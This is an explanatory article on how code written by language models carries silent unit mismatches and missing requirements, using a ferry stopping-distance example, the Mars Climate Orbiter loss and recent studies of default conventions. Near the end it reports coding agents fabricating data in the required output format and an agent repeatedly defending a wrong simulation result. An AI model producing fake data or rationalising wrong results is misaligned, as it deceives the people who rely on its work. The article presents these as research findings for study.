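# Wrong Units and Missing Requirements in Code Written by Language Models, and Why Review Misses Them

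## What unit mismatches and omitted requirements are

Unit mismatches and omitted requirements are two kinds of software error that leave a program running normally while it gives wrong results. In a unit mismatch, one part of a program produces a number in one unit, such as knots, and another part uses it as if it were in another, such as metres per second. In an omission, the code lacks a required behaviour, such as checking that a sensor reading is recent. Programmers made both errors long before language models wrote code, and language models make them too.

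A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. To write code, it uses the request, any project files and the code so far to give each possible next token a probability, then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Suppose the code so far ends in "speed times". The next tokens might spell 0.5144, which converts knots to metres per second, or 0.447, which converts miles per hour to metres per second. Both produce valid code. The model's choice depends on the patterns it learned in training and on any information about units in the request and files. A coding agent is a language model that can also read files, run programs and revise its own code.

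The specification is the standard for judging that code. It states what the code must do, must not do and may assume, and it may be a hundred pages long or two sentences in a ticket. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. The expected answer comes from the test oracle, which can be a hand calculation, a table of measurements or an older program. The test passes if the output matches the expected answer, even when both are wrong. Once the tests pass, the author, human or agent, usually opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a code base and shows reviewers the added and removed lines.

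A unit, such as the metre, knot or millisecond, is the scale in which a number expresses a quantity. A dimension, such as length or time, is the kind of quantity. Metres and feet share the dimension of length, but 3 metres plus 3 feet is neither 6 metres nor 6 feet. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) presents a small programming language based on this distinction, in which adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer converts one to the other.

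Units are one kind of convention, a choice that code depends on but the programming language does not enforce. Other conventions include whether depth is positive or negative, whether a list starts at 0 or 1, whether 03/04 falls in March or April, and which way a coordinate axis points. When a request doesn't specify a convention, the one the model uses is its default convention. A wrong convention usually causes a silent failure, which is a wrong result without an error message or a crash.

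### A ferry's stopping distance

Suppose a ferry has a speed log, an instrument that reports the ship's speed in knots. A function must take that reading and return the ferry's stopping distance in metres. It must also reject any reading older than 2 seconds.

The physics is short. A ship that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is *v*/2. The distance is the product of the two, d = v²/(2a). For this ferry *a* is 0.1 m/s². Ten knots is 5.144 m/s, so the right answer at 10 knots is 5.144² / 0.2, or 132.3 metres. In Python, a common programming language, a correct version looks like this:

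```python
def stopping_distance(speed_knots, age_seconds):
    if age_seconds > 2:
        raise ValueError("speed reading too old")
    v = speed_knots * 0.5144      # to metres per second
    return v**2 / (2 * 0.1)       # metres
```

Three small edits would each make the function faulty. Without the multiplication by 0.5144, it treats the 10 as metres per second. With 0.447 in place of 0.5144, it treats the 10 as miles per hour. Without the two lines that start with "if" and "raise", it accepts a reading of any age.

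| Version | Fresh reading of 10 knots | The same reading, 30 seconds old |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 132.3 m | refuses |
| Reads knots as metres per second | 500 m | refuses |
| Reads knots as miles per hour | 99.9 m | refuses |
| Never checks the age | 132.3 m | 132.3 m |

The formula squares the speed, so it squares the unit error too. Taking knots for metres per second overstates the speed by a factor of 1.94 and the distance by a factor of 3.78. Anyone who has watched this ferry dock would doubt 500 metres, and a crew that trusted it would brake too early. The 99.9-metre figure is more dangerous here, although its error is smaller. It is about a quarter too short but looks reasonable for a small ship, so nobody has a reason to question it, and a captain who trusted it would still be moving when the ship reached the quay.

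Every line in the version with no age check is correct, and the function returns the right distance when the reading is fresh. It returns a wrong distance only when the log fails. For example, if the log freezes at 6 knots while the ferry speeds up to 10, the function returns 47.6 metres, but the ferry needs 132.3.

The boundary between a unit mismatch and an omitted requirement is a bit fuzzy, since the 500-metre version also omits something, a multiplication. But the line that squares the raw reading computes a wrong distance at every speed above zero, so a reader can point to it, and any ordinary test with the right expected answer will expose it. A test exposes the missing age check only if it uses a stale reading, which someone who forgot the requirement would not think to try.

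Omissions also occur in code that doesn't involve physical quantities. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes generated web code in which a new route works but lacks the authentication check that every neighbouring route has, so unauthenticated users can use it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports on a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers who put omitted edge cases, misunderstandings and unconfirmed assumptions among the hardest bugs to diagnose in generated code.

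### Why the compiler accepts every version

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Many of those rules concern types, which specify what kind of data a name holds. Measured quantities are usually stored as floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. Ten knots and ten metres per second are stored as the same floating-point number, 10.0. Converting knots to metres per second requires multiplying by 0.5144, but if the code multiplies by 0.447 or skips the conversion, the result is still a floating-point number. The type doesn't record the unit, so the compiler accepts the code.

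A checker would have to track units as well as dimensions to catch a unit mismatch in the ferry example. Speed squared divided by acceleration is a length whether the speed is in knots, miles per hour or metres per second, so a checker that tracked only dimensions would accept all four versions.

The compiler doesn't catch the missing age check because the 2-second limit is in the specification, which the compiler doesn't read. A program that accepts older readings therefore compiles without error.

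*Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (2025) also distinguishes simple syntax errors, which compilers and linters (tools that flag suspicious code without running it) can catch, from deeper errors, which require analysis of what the program does. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that a call to an invented library function does little harm, because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. He sees the real risk in mistakes that the compiler or interpreter does not catch at once. All three faulty ferry functions contain mistakes of this kind.

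### The Mars Climate Orbiter

People make unit errors too. The best-known case is the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which launched on 11 December 1998. NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, four minutes into the engine burn that should have put it into orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to the units in one file.

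The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels. These slowly built up momentum, and small thrusters fired to shed it. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know the impulse of each one (force multiplied by time). A program on the ground calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. As a result, the software underestimated every push, treating it as less than a quarter of its true size.

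Each error was small, but there were many of them. The orbiter's solar array was lopsided, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. Over nine months the errors added up to about 170 kilometres. The planned closest approach was 226 kilometres above Mars. Engineers thought the craft could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres, but their later reconstruction put it at 57 kilometres.

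The software did not crash, but there were signs of the error. Format errors kept the file out of use for the first four months. The navigators began to use it in April 1999 and saw within a week that something was wrong. But they could directly measure only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line. They raised their doubts informally, by email. The software on board the orbiter was making the same calculation in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigation team did not learn of those data until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

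According to the developers' account in Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the team had reused software from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, whose thruster equation included the factor 4.45. The factor was buried in the formula with no obvious comment. The orbiter had a different thruster, so the team replaced the equation with one from the supplier, which was in English units and lacked the factor. The acceptance test did not catch this because the person who calculated the expected values by hand had made the same error. This is a shared error, in which the same misreading is in both the code and the test meant to check it. Leveson notes that the journalist James Oberg claimed that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had never specified the units, but the board and the developers both describe a specification that required metric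 units.

A decade later, NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quoted Tom Gavin of JPL: "People make errors. The problem here was not the error." Gavin blamed the failure to look at the system from end to end and find the error.

The orbiter's companion, Mars Polar Lander, was probably lost ten weeks later because of an omission in its software requirements. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could cut the engines, but they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. According to Leveson, engineers understood this behaviour, but the requirements did not describe it, and the designers did not make the software ignore the signal. The engines probably cut out 40 metres up, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls premature shutdown the probable cause, though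 the lander sent back no data that could confirm it. A safety team had listed this failure before the landing, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

Nor are such errors confined to spacecraft: Allen cites a 2017 study that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

### What may differ when a model writes the code

The most obvious difference is volume. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports nearly a million pull requests from coding agents in 2025 on GitHub, a code-hosting site. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, and found that agents' contributions were larger than those of humans. At Google, AI was generating 75% of new code by April 2026, according to a Business Insider report cited in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026). At this volume,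 even an unchanged error rate leaves many more errors in the code unless checking grows at the same pace. These figures don't show that a model makes more mistakes per line than a person does.

Reviewers also use style as a clue, because careless human code often looks careless. But in Willison's experience, code from a language model "will usually look fantastic", with good names, convincing comments and a logical structure, and this can lull a reader into trusting it. In the ferry function, the comment "to metres per second" would be just as true beside 0.447 as beside 0.5144, because both factors convert to metres per second and the comment omits the unit they convert from.

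The most important difference for checking is that models may repeat an error in the same direction. Human programmers also do this to some extent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

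Most of the shared failures came from one substitution. The specification referred to the smallest circle that could contain three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large and never too small. Other programs left out a required check on whether a condition applied at all, which is an omission in the strict sense. Still, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

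How much voting among programs helps depends on which models wrote them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs from different models delivered 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when all three came from the same model.

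Neither experiment was designed to measure unit errors, and neither shows whether models resemble one another more than programmers do. But the same worry applies directly to the ferry. If several people misread the speed log's units, some may assume metres per second and others miles per hour, and the conflicting results of 500 and 99.9 metres will prompt someone to check the specification. Several programs from one model could all return 99.9 metres, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look correct.

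## How common conventions in training data displace the one specified

Suppose a developer asks a language model to write the ferry's stopping-distance function and mentions that the speed log measures in knots. The model may still write code that treats the reading as metres per second. Whether it does depends on the probabilities it learned in training and how far the request shifts them.

### How training produces a default

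During training, a program slightly adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next in the training text. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token before the adjustment. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0.

Suppose a kind of code continues in metres per second 99 times out of 100 and in knots once. If the model gives metres per second a probability of *p*, its average penalty is −0.99 log *p* − 0.01 log(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *p* is 0.99, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in its data. The penalty does not depend on which unit a particular ship's instruments use.

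How common each unit is depends on the context. Code that mentions harbours and headings probably uses knots more often than code for a physics exercise does, so a well-trained model will be more likely to default to knots when those words appear.

A request can shift the probabilities further. One way to picture this is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes odds:

odds after the request = starting odds × strength of the request

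The strength is how many times more likely such a request is to come before code in knots than before code in metres per second. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and a model doesn't literally do this calculation. They assume starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of metres per second.

| Strength of the request | Odds of knots to metres per second | Probability of knots |
|---|---|---|
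| 1 (no mention of the unit) | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 50 (a distant or vague mention) | 50 : 99 | 34% |
| 99 | 99 : 99 | 50% |
| 500 (a clear mention) | 500 : 99 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 : 99 | 99% |

A clear statement beside the function might multiply the odds of knots by 500, which gives knots a probability of 500/599, or 83%. If the only mention is far back in a long document, or refers just to "the usual marine units", it might multiply the odds by only 50. The probability of knots is then 34%, so the model is still more likely to use the wrong unit.

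If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, even the clear request produces the wrong unit about one time in six. If it always picks the most likely token, the clear request always produces the right unit, but the vague one always produces the wrong unit, and running the model again repeats the error. Once the model has written a line that treats the speed as metres per second, later lines are more likely to do the same, because that line is now part of the text the model is continuing.

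The illustration leaves out that developers also train models to follow instructions, so a plain statement affects a model's output far more than it would in ordinary text. Measurements are needed to tell whether the effect is strong enough to overcome a default.

### Units in factual questions

The most direct measurements of the units models use by default come from *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven open models on currency, length and weight. The models were asked for the GDP per capita of 148 countries, the price of foods by weight, and the distances between cities. In the first part of the study, the questions did not specify a unit.

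| Question | Units the models chose |
|---|---|
| GDP per capita | US dollars 80%, local currency 17%, other 3% |
| Food prices in countries that use kilograms | kilograms 100% |
| Food prices in the United States | pounds 100% |
| Distances within Germany, Russia, China and Japan | kilometres 100% |
| Distances within the United States | miles 73%, kilometres 27% |

The models mostly used the unit in which people usually report a given kind of fact about a given place, rather than favouring one system overall.

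The researchers then asked the same questions with a stated unit, such as Australia's GDP per capita in yen. They scored each model at 100 minus its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. The default unit gave the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and in 22 of those its lead over the next-best unit was statistically significant. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same prices per pound.

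When the largest models had to answer at once, their scores in other currencies were 72% lower than in dollars. Prompting them to explain their reasoning step by step first nearly eliminated the gap, but the answers cost about 300% more to produce. The smaller models recovered only part of the loss, going from 77% below their dollar score to 44% below. In 91% of the currency explanations, the models still started from a dollar figure, but explaining let them write out the conversion.

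This is good evidence that models have default units and are less accurate outside them, but it is weaker evidence about code. Bui and colleagues asked for facts rather than programs, and the models they tested are now old. An answer in Eritrean nakfa also requires an obscure exchange rate and some arithmetic, while the ferry function needs one well-known constant. The score also doesn't distinguish a wrong conversion from a missing one. An answer could be 120% too high because the model gave the price per kilogram when asked for the price per pound, or because it tried to convert and got the arithmetic wrong.

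### Coding instructions that oppose a habit

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested whether models obey explicit instructions about how to write code. Each of 12 programming tasks came with six constraints. Tang chose two of the six in advance because they ruled out what a model would probably do by default, such as using Python's own parser to analyse code. A scoring program checked the code from 247 completed runs.

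The generated code violated ordinary constraints in 1 of 988 checks (about 0.1%) and constraints that opposed a default in 46 of 494 (about 9%). Tang tried three ways of writing the constraints, from terse tags to full sentences, and found no detectable difference between them.

Tang's summary gives a failure rate of 10 to 100% for opposing constraints, but this range covers only the constraints that models broke. Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two web tasks that required CSS Modules, a method that keeps a page's styling rules in a separate file. The models kept putting the styling directly into the page code, and failed these two constraints in 81% and 90% of runs. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because one of the tasks also required all the output to be in a single file, which conflicts with using a separate style file.

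A follow-up tested one leading model on eight prohibitions unrelated to styling. The model never broke six of them, including bans on Python's logging module and on a popular library for checking data. It broke the ban on urllib, a Python module for handling web addresses, in all nine runs of that task. The model built its own network connection, as instructed, but imported part of urllib to split up the address. Tang notes that the ban may have been too broad, since the model did avoid the part of urllib that makes connections.

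So models usually follow a stated constraint, and when they break it, they tend to revert to the same convention each time. Tang also reports cases in which a model described a constraint correctly in a plan or review and then broke it, or overlooked a violation, in the code. Tang admits that the evidence for this is thin. In the review stage, models were too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times. But if the pattern holds, a developer who asks the model to repeat the ferry's unit and is told "knots" has learned little about whether the code will use knots.

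Models also default to familiar libraries and programming languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models. In up to 45% of cases, they used popular libraries such as NumPy, a package for numerical work, that the task didn't need and the reference solution didn't use. For new projects that needed high performance, the models chose Python 58% of the time, although it is a poor fit, and never chose Rust, a language built for speed. In the 2025 version of the study, all the models had nearly the same pattern of library use on a set of benchmark tasks, with the same three libraries used most. Asking a second model may therefore not help much if it has the same default.

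Models sometimes ignore the programming language a prompt specifies, which is more clearly an error than choosing Python when no language is named. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema et al., 2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama replied in Python to a prompt that asked for a Java function and supplied its first lines in Java. Across ten mostly small or older models, wrong-language answers tended to be in Python or in a language with syntax similar to the requested one, such as Java in place of C#. An explicit language keyword in the prompt helped most, while instructions in ordinary prose had limited influence.

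### Python with its rules changed

In earlier research, researchers tested whether models would apply a changed rule of a programming language after being told about the change. Python numbers the items in a list starting from 0. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) described a version of Python that starts from 1, as R and MATLAB do. On the 53 programming problems where the change mattered, the success rate of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. On the full set of 164 problems, it fell from 87.4% to 68.2%.

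GPT-4 could usually apply the changed rule, which counts positions from 1, when that was the whole task. Wu and colleagues tested this with very short programs, such as one that prints item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in normal Python and "t" under the changed rule. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right. On longer programs, where it also had other work to do, it predicted the correct output only 24.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% under the normal rule.

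In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 real Python functions and added a line at the top of each that swapped the names of two built-in functions. If the line swaps "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text, correct code has to use "print" to measure length. On average, every model gave a higher probability to the original code, which was now wrong, than to the correct code, and in some families the gap was wider for larger models. Chat models, which had to pick between the two versions, did little better. OpenAI's were right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10 to 18%.

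These results come from 2023 models, and few programmers would swap "len" and "print". The changed rules in both experiments may also be harder to work with for reasons unrelated to how common they are in training data.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this objection with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. The researchers gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with its complete formal rules, and asked for the final value of each variable. In one version, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that "+" subtracted and "−" added. In another, the researchers replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a rare alphabet with no meaning in programming. Both versions force a model to look up what each symbol does, but only in the first do the rules contradict a meaning the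 model has already learned.

| Model | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 84–95% | 41–63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 94–99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 94–100% | 97–98% |

The ranges cover two ways of writing the rules. For the two OpenAI models, swapped symbols lowered accuracy much more than unfamiliar ones, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly fell on these short, human-written programs. On very long, machine-generated ones, it fell from 69% with normal symbols to 26% or 39% with swapped ones. Unfamiliar symbols also lowered it, to 47% or 49%, so much of the drop with swapped symbols does reflect difficulty.

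All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their task was to predict what a program does, not to write one. The contrast still suggests that putting units in variable names could help. A variable called "speed" that holds knots resembles the swapped symbols, because a familiar name carries an unexpected meaning. The name "speed_knots" repeats the correct unit every time the variable appears, so the model doesn't have to rely on a distant mention of it.

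### Is frequency the cause?

Much of the evidence above is consistent with models defaulting to whatever is common in their training data, but that does not show that frequency is the cause. Bui and colleagues, for example, infer what is common from how people normally report such facts, rather than by counting units in a training set.

Wu and colleagues had models add two-digit numbers in different number bases. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in computing. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 60% right in base 8 and 74% in base 16, against 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy in base 9 to 88%. Both the advantage of common bases and the gain from extra evidence are expected on the Bayesian picture. But the link between familiarity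 and accuracy is still a correlation, and Wu and colleagues estimated which bases were common rather than counting them.

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) notes that models default to Python when nobody specifies a language, and that they score higher on Python than on other languages. It suggests that both probably come from the large share of Python in the training data, and does not treat either as the cause of the other.

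*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a model's training data to test whether the frequency of a pattern affects the model's preference for it. The experiment used English verbs that can take two sentence patterns, as in "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book". The researchers gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, extra training in which the conventional pattern for ten verbs was three times as frequent. The model's preference moved towards that pattern by 0.73 on the study's scale. When they tripled the unconventional pattern instead, the preference moved the other way by only 0.29. Frequency therefore had a causal effect, at least in this small case, but the effect was larger for the conventional pattern. If the same is true of code, adding examples in a rare unit would weaken a default more slowly than adding examples in the common unit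 would strengthen it.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) intervened earlier, in the main stage of training. They edited documents in the training data, for example to stop two terms from appearing together, and then repeated that part of the training. Their case studies concern factual knowledge and gender bias. They conclude that a model's behaviour depends on more than how often terms appear together, and that current methods of finding the relevant documents leave part of that behaviour unexplained.

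Later training is another likely cause. After the main stage, developers train a model further on example answers, which human annotators often write to a standard pattern. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,012 questions from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests instructions that break such patterns, such as a request for code without comments. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, scored 76 out of 100 on the English questions. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to the conventions of the example answers, not to how often those conventions appear on the web. Reasoning models generally did better, but not always on code. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model scored 54 overall, against 40 for the ordinary version, but 80 against 85 on code without comments.

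In *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs*, Kotzbauer showed ten models 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets and asked which would run faster. In every pair, the snippet in the more conventional style was slower. Each model scored near zero, with high confidence, on at least one family of snippets, but the families differed from model to model. The frequency of each style in training data does not easily explain this variation, because models that had absorbed the same proportions from the same public code should have failed on the same families.

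These experiments are good evidence that changing how often a pattern appears in training changes what a model prefers. That the frequency of a unit in training data explains unit errors in generated code is a stronger claim, and it remains a plausible inference because none of the experiments varied the proportion of knots to metres per second in the training code and then tested the model on a function like the ferry's.

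### Defaults inside a real project

Many of these tests put a model in a nearly empty context, which is rare in real work. In Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz argues that such tests reveal little about how a model behaves at work. A model asked for a web framework in an empty chat will probably recommend React, the most common one, but in a project full of files for Svelte, a less common framework, it will recommend Svelte. Mastykarz concludes that developers should test models with real project files and realistic tasks.

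Mastykarz argues this without measuring it, but a later experiment supports much of the argument. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that a coding agent reads before it starts. The file called for one convention and the existing code used another. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to report progress with "print" or with a logging module. Each kind appeared in both directions, so a general preference for one option could not decide the result. Two current agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

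The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own settings telling the agents to follow the code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, the share that matched the code rose to 91.4%. For most everyday conventions, then, current agents follow a clear instruction rather than their own default. The partial exceptions were how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. This could be because its defaults were strong for those choices or because it gave more weight to the existing code.

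The same result shows that context can also cause errors. The instruction files in the experiment were out of date, and the agents followed them. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly wrote code that matched the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. Suppose the ferry's instruction file still describes an old speed log that reported metres per second. An agent that followed the file could then use the wrong unit.

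Mastykarz's example also works partly because a framework is easy to see. A Svelte project has Svelte syntax in file after file, while a unit can be almost invisible. The ferry's code may pass the speed through a dozen functions as a plain number called "speed", with the word "knots" appearing only in the instrument's manual. An agent without that manual may learn no more about the unit from thousands of lines of code than it would from an empty chat.

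## Unit errors found in generated code

When a model is given a number named "speed" without its unit, it may write code whose results are wrong by a factor of two, a hundred or a thousand. The larger errors aren't always easier to notice, because that also depends on what the program does with the number and whether the wrong result still looks plausible.

### The main kinds

Each line below could appear in a ferry company's software and runs without raising an error. The comments give the facts that the code gets wrong.

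```python
if age_seconds > 2000: reject()              # the limit is 2000 milliseconds
east = 10 * math.sin(30)                     # heading is 30 degrees; sin() takes radians
charge_card(25)                              # fare is 25 dollars; charge_card() takes cents
clearance = 12 - 3                           # depth in feet minus draught in metres
datetime.strptime("03/04/2026", "%m/%d/%Y")  # the date is 3 April
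east = 10 * math.cos(0)                      # compass heading 0 is north, not east
```

| Kind of error | The code's result | The right result | Would it look odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds and milliseconds | accepts readings up to 33 minutes old | accepts readings up to 2 seconds old | no |
| Degrees and radians | 9.9 knots westward | 5 knots eastward | on a map |
| Dollars and cents | a charge of $0.25 | a charge of $25 | on a receipt |
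| Feet and metres | 9 m of water under the hull | 0.7 m | no |
| Date order | 4 March | 3 April | no |
| Coordinate frame | 10 knots eastward | 10 knots northward | on a map |

The first error is a factor of 1,000, but the program works correctly as long as the speed log does. The opposite mistake, comparing an age in milliseconds with a limit of 2, would reject almost every reading, so the first trial would expose it. Whether anyone notices a money error also depends on its direction. A passenger who pays $2,500 for a $25 ticket will complain, but one who pays 25 cents may not. The conversion factor also varies by currency. The yen has no smaller unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so code that always multiplies by 100 overcharges a hundredfold in yen and undercharges tenfold in dinars.

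Angle errors don't change the result by a fixed factor. Because a sine always lies between −1 and 1, the faulty line never produces an impossible speed and would pass a check on the range of its output. The coordinate error is even subtler, because it leaves the ship's speed correct and changes only its direction. It confuses compass headings, which run clockwise from north, with the angles in school trigonometry, which run anticlockwise from east. A ship heading north-west appears to be going south-east, but one heading north-east comes out right, so a programmer who tested only a heading of 45 degrees would see nothing wrong.

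The code in the depth example subtracts a ferry's draught (the depth of its hull below the waterline) in metres from a water depth in feet. Twelve feet is 3.66 metres, so a ferry with a draught of 3 metres has 66 centimetres to spare. The code reports 9 metres, which is an ordinary figure for a harbour.

Date errors are only sometimes silent. If a program reads day-first dates as month-first, 221 of the 365 dates in a normal year stop it with an error, because their day is above 12 and can't be a month. Another 12, such as 5 May, are read correctly. The remaining 132 silently become different dates.

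### An account from one simulation project

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) gives a first-hand account of unit errors in generated code from a research project. The project simulated the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil in a hot tube with methane flowing through it. The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering and had never studied fluid flow or used MOOSE, the open-source simulation software. Codex and Claude Code each built versions of the simulation in six stages of increasing complexity.

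One of Claude's versions set the molar mass of carbon to 12, which is correct in grams per mole, but the formula needed kilograms per mole, so the value was 1,000 times too large. The researcher had given Claude four explicit rules about the physics, drawn from the scientific literature, but none about units. The effect of this error is hard to isolate because the same version contained several others. Codex made a coordinate error, swapping the directions along and across the tube in the first three stages.

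Codex also set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. Chiang and He call this silent drift, in which an unchecked value enters at an early stage and later stages use it. The test at that stage required the gas in the centre of the tube to move twice as fast as the gas at the inlet. That ratio doesn't depend on the inlet speed, so the wrong value passed and remained through 13 further prompts.

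Chiang and He list the inlet speed under unit and parameter errors, but the mistake was probably a wrong temperature rather than a unit mismatch. The speed is calculated from the flow rate, pressure and temperature of the gas and the width of the tube, and using the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin instead of the inlet temperature of 300 kelvin gives 14.6. A unit mismatch would also have passed the test, because multiplying every speed by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged.

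The other failure mode is the false summit, a simulation that runs to completion and looks physically reasonable but uses the wrong physics. Both agents initially used a transport equation that holds only for a gas of constant density, although the density in this tube varied fourfold. In the simulation, methane disappeared in the heated part of the tube, as it would if it were reacting with the copper. Running the simulation with the reactions switched off exposes the error, because no methane should then disappear.

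Claude defended a wrong result in which graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The cause was an inverted formula for gas density. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas supplies material for it. Challenged twice more, Claude gave a more detailed version of the argument, then reframed it and reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the inverted formula only by auditing the code by hand, which also turned up the unit inconsistencies. An independent estimate from published values puts the time at around 100 seconds, so the half-second result should have prompted that audit regardless of Claude's explanations.

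This is one person's experience with one project, and the same person classified the errors. It is good evidence of how a unit mismatch can survive in working code, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Code written from physics papers

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a wider range of physics. In each of 30 tasks, an agent was given a published paper and had to write code from scratch to reproduce the paper's numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

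Agents often described an equation correctly and then got a sign, an index or a scaling factor wrong in the code. In a task about laser pulses, the code left out a step that puts time zero where the next calculation expects it. The pulse therefore came 500 femtoseconds too early, and its intensity was almost zero throughout the period of interest. In a particle-physics task, the agent replaced the paper's formulation with a more common modern one, then misread the paper's symbol *k* as a quantity from the modern version. A strong default convention would produce this kind of substitution.

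Errors like these often raise no exception, and the agents did little to look for them. In one electrodynamics task, the scripts ran without an error but produced no output. Qiu and colleagues report that agents almost never reasoned backwards from an anomaly to its cause. They typically accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases they made up data in the required format. A unit mismatch is even harder to notice than an empty file, because the file contains numbers that may look reasonable.

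PRBench doesn't separate unit and sign errors from other causes of failure, so its scores are little help in estimating how common these errors are. Some of the lost marks may also be due to the papers, many of which only partly specify numerical details such as step sizes and starting values.

### Calculations written out in prose

Unit errors are easier to count in word problems than in code, because the model writes out a calculation and gives one answer. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on problems that stated the same quantities in different ways. The unit problems used a smaller unit than the answer required. For example, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the question asks for their total length in metres.

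Four of the systems answered between 97.1% and 99.9% of these 1,000 questions correctly. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, answered 69.9% correctly, but 98% when the same problems used the larger unit throughout. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In the problem about the carpenter's boards, it correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres and then gave the answer as 3,630 metres.

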